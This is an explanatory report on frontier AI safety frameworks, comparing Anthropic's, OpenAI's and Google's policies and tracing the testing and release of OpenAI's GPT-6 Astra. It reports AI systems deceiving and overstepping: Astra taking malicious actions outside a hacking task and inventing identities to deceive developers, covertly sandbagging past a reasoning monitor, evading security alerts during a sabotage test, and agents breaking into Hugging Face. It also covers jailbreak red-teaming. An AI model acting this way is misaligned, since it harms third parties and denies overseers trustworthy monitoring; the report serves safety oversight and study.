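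The rewrite also dropped a duty that was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher required an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that this was increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the threshold. Anthropic had already done much of the work by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, but it was no longer obliged to do the same for the next model.

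### The argument over the rewrite

Nobody disputes that Anthropic made a large change. Karnofsky says its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. People disagree about how binding those promises were and whether Anthropic should have kept them.

Karnofsky's defence is mostly about the design of the old policy. ASL-3 had given staff a difficult but achievable goal, and they worked hard to reach it. ASL-4 was generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. Staff had to choose between long shots and ordinary improvements, and they lost their sense of urgency.

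Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would have the effect that supporters of a pause want. As long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, he expects most people to see a pause as crying wolf. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping to raise the alarm would be the best option, but he does not want the company to commit to doing so in advance. His reasoning also differs from Anthropic's official account in that he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

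Another argument for the rewrite is that the prospect of a ruinous pause discourages honesty. A company facing one has a strong incentive to decide that its model has not crossed the threshold, and vague words like "significantly" in the thresholds would often let it do so. This is a real problem, but Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

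The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on what the company does, but says its basic design principle is flexibility. The escape clause weakens the charge of a broken promise but does not refute it, because Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

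Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and stop, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also think its new public reports on risk and its published safety goals make up for some of what was lost.

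They still see drawbacks. A company that breaks a promise to pause faces scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while one that publishes a report admitting to high risk and carries on will not provoke the same reaction. Other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. And if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

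Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys the most capable models. Anthropic could keep these promises with little sacrifice, whatever its rivals did. The collective-action argument is a reason not to promise a pause that could last years, but it does not explain why Anthropic left out these smaller commitments.

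### What OpenAI and Google say about rivals

OpenAI's exception has more conditions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases or develops a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

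The last condition prevents companies from taking turns to undercut each other, because OpenAI can lower its safeguards towards a careless rival's level but never below it. The condition about overall risk is easier to get around, because it weakens as dangerous models spread, just as Amazon's baseline does.

Google took a position similar to Anthropic's a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It attached no conditions like OpenAI's. Google had never advertised a promise to pause as prominently as Anthropic had, which may be why this wording attracted less criticism.

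### When Anthropic would have to wait

Anthropic replaced its old promise with commitments for three situations involving competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's automated research threshold.

Suppose Anthropic has such a model and its security is at SL3. It cannot show that a foreign intelligence agency would fail to steal the weights, and it needs 18 months to reach SL4. The table applies the three commitments to this case, then adds a fourth situation that none of them was written for.

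| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Two rivals have such models, and both have SL4 security and strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
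| One rival has a much better filter against jailbreaks, at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| One of the two rivals with such models has only SL2 security | Nothing specific to this situation | No |

In the first situation, Anthropic's obligation to delay lapses if a rival catches up after nine months, even if the security work is only half done. In the second, Anthropic has to wait the full 18 months if it takes that long to match its rivals. The commitment is strictest when all the other developers are being careful, which is also when a delay is least likely to let a reckless developer take the lead.

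In the fourth situation, one careless competitor frees Anthropic from any duty to delay, because the second commitment applies only if all competitors with such models are well protected. Anthropic designed its collective-action argument for this case. If it judged the industry-wide risk to be high and went ahead mainly because rivals already posed that risk, it would have to explain this publicly and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, would have to approve the report.

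Under its old policy, Anthropic could have invoked the escape clause in this fourth situation, but otherwise it would have had to stop. OpenAI could relax its safeguards under its own clause but would have to keep them stronger than the careless rival's. Anthropic has not promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the weakest company's, although its commitment to maintain ASL-3 protections has a similar effect for known weapons.

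Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it cannot tell whether a rival is a month or a year behind. Its obligations to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information. With biological weapons, by contrast, it added safeguards because it could not rule out the danger.

These clauses may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met the automated research threshold. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk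 from those models was low. With OpenAI and Google also at the frontier, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it was alone in the lead. The obligation most likely to apply is the one to match rivals' protections when those rivals are well protected, and it would lapse if any one of them was not.

Anthropic can still choose to wait, and on 30 November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) specifies that the delay applies to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development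 infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be built safely.

Amodei also proposed a fixed waiting period before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Nolan reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will voluntarily try 14 days. A fixed wait does not depend on evidence about rivals, and outsiders with access could easily check it. But 14 days is far too short to build the security that Anthropic recommends for such a model.

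## Staffing the framework and taking a model from testing to release

A company needs people to run the tests, build the safeguards and decide whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. Evaluation staff build and run the tests for dangerous abilities. Safeguards staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests and build classifiers to catch those it fails to refuse. Security staff protect the model's weights and isolate the machines used for risky experiments. Policy staff write the framework and work out what it requires in particular cases.

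Companies also use a lot of outside expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, gives several examples. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience took one biology test so that OpenAI could compare the model's performance with theirs, and another 12 did the same for a second test. Fourteen outside experts advised on thresholds, and 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders attended a two-day workshop on future threats.

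### Turnover at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team, set up to assess catastrophic risks, has changed leaders often. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the job of leading it in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the job at about $550,000, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025). OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he held the job for about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI.

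The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now have these responsibilities, but there is disagreement about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team.

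OpenAI had already brought safety closer to research. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety, Johannes Heidecke. The head of ethics and the chief futurist left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the company's personnel changes more to strategy than to the wider exodus of AI talent. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had also dissolved three earlier safety teams: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

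There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. A central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and a biologist who works beside the engineers may design better tests. The argument is more convincing for testing than for deciding. With Astra, somebody had to weigh hacking, weight security and the model's own conduct together. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra roughly a week after the reported break-up, so the process was still working in August. But that is only one case, and it came soon after an embarrassing security incident.

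### Who can approve a release

At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks of the company's models and draft the Risk Report, a periodic public account of those risks and of why the company went ahead with them. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and outside experts usually comment as well. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

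The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision afterwards, with the report and the internal criticism attached. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks. The board used to approve the tests in advance, but Anthropic dropped this in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

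At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report. Until July 2026, the company promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Staff can't veto a release, but bad evidence is harder for two executives to ignore if 200 colleagues have read it.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a board committee on safety and security can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under Google's February 2025 framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" were to approve a response to a dangerous model. The framework listed Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples, but did not specify which of them had to agree.

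### What sets off a round of tests

Anthropic used to tie its tests to the growth of its models. From October 2024, it ran a full assessment whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements made after the main training had accumulated. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. Before October 2024, the interval was three months, and Anthropic found that teams were running tests so often that they had too little time to improve the tests.

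Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, or if it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those earlier models. In the second case, it has 30 days from reaching that conclusion to publish, so the model may have been in use inside the company for some time before outsiders learn of the risk.

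OpenAI has added a "blocking" alignment evaluation for models like Astra because a model can do damage before release, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Staff can't use the model internally until it passes, and OpenAI then restricts access for an initial period.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test measures only what the testers can get the model to do, so they try different prompts, give it tools, let it work for a long time and allow it several attempts. They may also train it further on the task. This is called elicitation.

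Refusals are a particular problem in testing because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets no marks, even if it could have answered correctly. Testers can use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has trained not to refuse, or correct the score for refusals.

OpenAI uses a set of 60 multiple-choice questions to test practical knowledge needed to make a biological threat, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. On another 16, it refused or gave only a safe, partial answer. OpenAI counts those as correct, which raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, and that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either adjustment puts Astra above the threshold, although its raw score is well below it.

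Companies also have to decide how much elicitation is enough. Anthropic's first policy set a figure of 1% of compute. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort its likely adversaries would make. The new standard is closer to what matters, since a state that stole a model might spend a great deal on it, but it is much harder for an auditor to check.

### What a low score can show

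When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. For this reason, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability.

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes a stronger argument. One approach is to find an easier task that any model with the dangerous ability could do, and show that the model fails at that too, despite serious efforts to elicit its best performance. A model that succeeds at the easier task may still lack the dangerous ability.

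OpenAI used this approach to conclude that Astra was below its Critical level in biology, which concerns help with new and highly dangerous threats. One of its tests covers 411 small mutations of a human protein. OpenAI gives the model laboratory measurements for about half and asks it to predict the rest. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably can't do the dangerous work either. Astra scored 0.40 out of a perfect 1, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 0.60.

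Astra also did not reach the thresholds on the other three tests for the Critical level. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary and says they were difficult to set. The four results are some evidence that Astra is below Critical, but this evidence is limited because nobody knows what score a dangerous model would get.

A low score can be weak evidence of what a model knows, as with Astra's 0% on a protein test that OpenAI is retiring. Each task gave the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Astra probably wasn't giving the kind of answer the test required, since nobody had told it that only one candidate was correct. Some interim versions worked that out from the name of a setting in the test software, which contained the words "single_true".

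Tests of a model's behaviour have the same limitation. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks, each with an easier but forbidden route to the answer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the forbidden target in 55% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. Britain's AI Security Institute then simulated a hacking task in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. In some, it wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

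Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was simulated, so these attacks may overstate what it would do in a real one. They still show that finding no attacks in one test is weak evidence for a general claim.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI has retired two tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because they were saturated, and it may retire two of its four biology tests for the same level. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a given level but not how far beyond it the model is, which OpenAI needed to know about Astra.

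ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

Astra may have achieved some of these results from memory. In one task it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, but it recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control of the program. OpenAI then built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these too, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. A test like this has to be rebuilt for each generation, because later models' training data will include information about the flaws.

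### Models that notice the test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to possibly being in a test in 41% of samples of Astra's written reasoning at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 28% at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

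A model that knows it is being tested might behave better or hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI checked whether Astra could sandbag by telling it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

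OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". This experiment weakens any argument that rests on low scores, because the company needs some other reason to think the model was trying to do well. It doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord.

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI took about 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's use and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step of each in a simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI compared only the cases where neither model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

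That comparison is useful, but it can only rule out suspicions that a model writes down. Astra can do much more without writing anything than earlier models could. The British institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was under 4 minutes.

### Turning scores into a judgment

No formula combines the results. Anthropic asks for a written argument, and OpenAI compares scores with indicative thresholds before making a judgment. OpenAI's results for the High level in biology, which concerns help to novices, were as follows.

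| What the test covers | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

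The four thresholds come from experts' scores on the same questions. Astra passed three of them. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat it as High, but said that further laboratory trials with people might change the conclusion.

OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion about AI self-improvement, where Astra stayed below High. Astra solved 32 of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, but OpenAI had set its indicative threshold higher than that. Small changes in where a company sets such a threshold can decide the classification, which is a good reason to set it before seeing the results.

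### GPT-6 Astra: the first warning

OpenAI's cybersecurity designation of Astra is the best-documented case so far of a company taking a model through the whole procedure. The process began in early August 2026, when a few days of internal tests showed a large advance in the model's hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day.

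In July, agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had already tightened its controls and paused some training in response.

In response to the warning about Astra, OpenAI added more controls while testing continued. It isolated the test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation, with staff ready to interrupt dangerous activity. Any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements had to stop until it did.

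### The evidence for the Critical level

To reach Critical, a model must be able, without human guidance, to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target. ExploitBench was saturated, so OpenAI relied on newer tests and its own experts.

The experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. It had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to contribute ideas. That restriction matters because the Critical definition is about what a model can do alone, and in most such research a human steers the model away from dead ends.

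After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers.

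Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On a strict reading, a browser and an operating system may not amount to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI was still right to give its own successes more weight than Irregular's failures, because a success shows that the model has the ability, and the model may have failed only because testers gave it too little time or help. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

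### Testing Astra's safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra to attack others and against Astra attacking systems on its own initiative. To counter malicious users, it trained the model to refuse. It also used classifiers that read the model's internal activity and pause an answer while a second system checks it. It made both the refusals and the monitoring stricter for accounts that looked risky.

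Testers first checked the model's refusals without the other layers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They then tested the complete system with old jailbreaks, variations on them, and an automated search for new ones. One part of that search used about 200,000 chip-hours, equivalent to one chip running for nearly 23 years. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them.

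Four outside firms also looked for jailbreaks and received feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI rated each jailbreak they found by how many restrictions it bypassed and how much of the model's skill it preserved, since some jailbreaks make a model answer badly. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards separately and found that Astra refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95% compared with 99%.

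OpenAI addressed the second danger by adding a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. It tested a similar internal system by instructing Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's infrastructure without getting caught. A sensitive monitor with access to everything Astra did caught almost every attempt. The system OpenAI actually uses did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team. The monitor also runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor pauses or ends the task.

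### The decision and the terms of release

OpenAI staff summarised this work in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical designation and four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI released Astra to the general public with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work first, with vetted defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop everyone else's legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be able to review a flagged action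 and continue, but for customers using the programming interface, the task would stop.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need some of this ability because they have to know whether a flaw is exploitable before they decide how urgently to fix it. But keeping the ability away from attackers then depends heavily on OpenAI's vetting of applicants. Approved users still face limits, and in a separate test covering arbitrary cyber tasks, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests.

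The case for release is weaker on what Astra might do on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it often writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI was still confident enough to release the model because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely to respect restrictions. However, Astra often recognises tests of this kind. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress this limitation and to say that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere.

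### Where the process can fail

Outside testers often have very little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, including only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Astra's attack on the browser took 41 hours in all, so a single run of that length would have taken more than half of Apollo's three days. The British institute also had limited time and could not finish tests that would have addressed the weakest part of OpenAI's case by measuring how well monitors would catch Astra when it worked as an agent.

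A second problem is that the staff who find dangers usually work for people who want to ship the product. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one executive makes this worse, because that executive can settle a disagreement before the chief executive or the board hears of it. Every company has to weigh safety against speed, and it is better to do so near the top, with the objections in writing. Anthropic's practice of sending internal criticism to the board along with the Risk Report is an easy way to do part of this, although the board sees the criticism only after the decision.

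Anthropic has a different weakness, because the same person, the RSO, proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation, decides how to interpret it and approves releases under it. Staff can also report violations to the RSO, though Anthropic provides other channels. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

This arrangement has advantages. A senior scientist understands the evidence, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. The chief executive must also approve each Risk Report, and only the board can change the policy. But the policy's terms are vague, so an RSO who wants to release a model has plenty of room to allow it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having someone with no part in approving releases interpret the policy.

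## Checking that the company keeps to its framework

Compliance with a framework is easiest to check on the day a model comes out, when the company publishes its test results and describes its safeguards. After that, a filter can stop working or a deadline can slip without anyone outside noticing. Most of the checking between releases falls to the company's own staff, and outsiders depend on what the company chooses or is legally required to tell them.

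Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, after a year under its policy. Besides the tests that ran three days late, it admitted to three other shortfalls. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It had also replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that it needed a better way to track compliance.

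### How Anthropic tracks its own compliance

The main tool for checking that Anthropic keeps to its framework is now the Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to describe its current safeguards in each report. The company must then keep to that description or disclose any departure, even a temporary one, usually in the next report. If it has started using a powerful new model internally since the last report, it must also discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable. Readers can therefore compare each report with the one before.

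Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The second is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July, because the policy allows 30 days between a report's cutoff date and its publication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a 30-day gap would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 check the draft section on misalignment against internal messages, documents and code. The check took 24 minutes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the result. Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident when it could have published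 an outline. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. As Claude pointed out, a model's review of its maker's assessment of that model is not independent, but readers did learn that senior staff had disagreed about the risk rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact their review but did not.

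The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's plans, with dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to report whether it has met each one, and to try not to make a goal easier simply because the company couldn't meet it.

Anthropic staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those that proved unfounded, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that matters for safety. Anthropic may also tell the public, but does not have to. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether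 something might break the policy, which should encourage questions from people who would hesitate to accuse a colleague.

Anthropic must also commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the board, but the review does not cover whether the report assessed the risk correctly.

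### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google publish most of their evidence when they release a model, OpenAI in a system card and Google in a safety report such as the one for Gemini 4 Argon. These documents can cover a single model in more detail than a company-wide report can. OpenAI sometimes revises a card after release, as it did with Astra's.

The weakness of publishing reports only at model releases is that a company may never release its most capable model. Anthropic's August report covers an internal model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic has no plans to release. If Anthropic published only at releases, outsiders might not know that Model 2 existed.

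OpenAI publishes between releases when it thinks the news is important enough. For example, it announced its concerns about Astra almost four weeks before the model came out. But a company with a fixed schedule has to publish even when it would rather not, and readers will notice if a report is late.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets any employee report a possible violation and commits the company to investigating it. On paper, this resembles Anthropic's arrangement, but Anthropic has published more detail about who receives the reports and what the board is told.

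### One Roadmap goal from start to finish

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for red-teaming the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and it wanted the new method, which would probably use a lot of automation, to do at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined.

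Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped. In one of these goals, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. It planned to judge success by writing a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

Anthropic met the goal on 6 October and announced this on 19 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The system attempted the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, making 24 comparisons. It beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

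This is an impressive result, and the goal was a good one, with a date, an opponent and a test that Anthropic could have failed. But the goal was about the participants' collective ability, and the comparison was with the single best entry in each contest. Suppose the participants find 20 different ways past a classifier, and the automated system finds one that works slightly better than any of them. The system would win the comparison, even though Anthropic would learn about far more weaknesses from the participants. The goal also covered chemical weapons, while the published comparison covers only biological ones.

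Anthropic says it judges its findings more substantial in aggregate, "which is the test we set". It may be right, but an outsider can't check without knowing how it scored the entries and how many distinct weaknesses each side found. As of October, Anthropic had promised a fuller account but not yet given one.

The other goals that Anthropic has closed or changed had more mixed results.

| Goal | Due in 2026 | What Anthropic reported |
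|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March; in May it decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April | Had begun two by 2 April |
| Complete the first phase of a prototype for working under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but without a focus on physical security |
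| Prototype a way to prove which model produced an output | 30 September | Achieved, under a broader name |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July | As of 8 July, counted its Advanced AI Framework as fulfilling the goal |
| Check that training and behaviour fit Claude's Constitution, its published principles for the model | 1 October | Retired the goal on 19 October; some testing was less extensive than intended |

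A record like this shows that people did the work, and roughly when. Because Anthropic keeps the old wording, readers can also see where the results differ from the goals. The record is much weaker evidence that the work was good enough, since Anthropic chose the goals, interpreted them and judged whether it had met them.

For its Constitution goal, Anthropic planned to check a sample of its training data regularly. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. Stopping may well have been a sensible use of staff time, but readers can't tell whether the check found nothing new because the data was fine or because the check was poor at finding problems.

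The timing of the goals may matter more than the marks. Anthropic wrote in the Roadmap that its systems might automate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November 2026 it said it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Two of the largest goals were still open in October: setting up comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, due on 1 January 2027, and a broad programme of security improvements, due on 1 July.

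### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a failure that its first Risk Report had missed. Anthropic uses outside vendors whose contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 it launched its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the contractors' conversations bypassed those classifiers until April 2026.

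According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vendors vetted these people, and many vendors' screening was too weak to keep out even the relatively unskilled attackers the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the staff who review suspicious conversations. Routine monitoring is therefore unlikely to have exposed the gap, but The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found it. An outside tip in April 2026 concerned a separate incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic may have found the gap while investigating that incident,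 but this is a guess.

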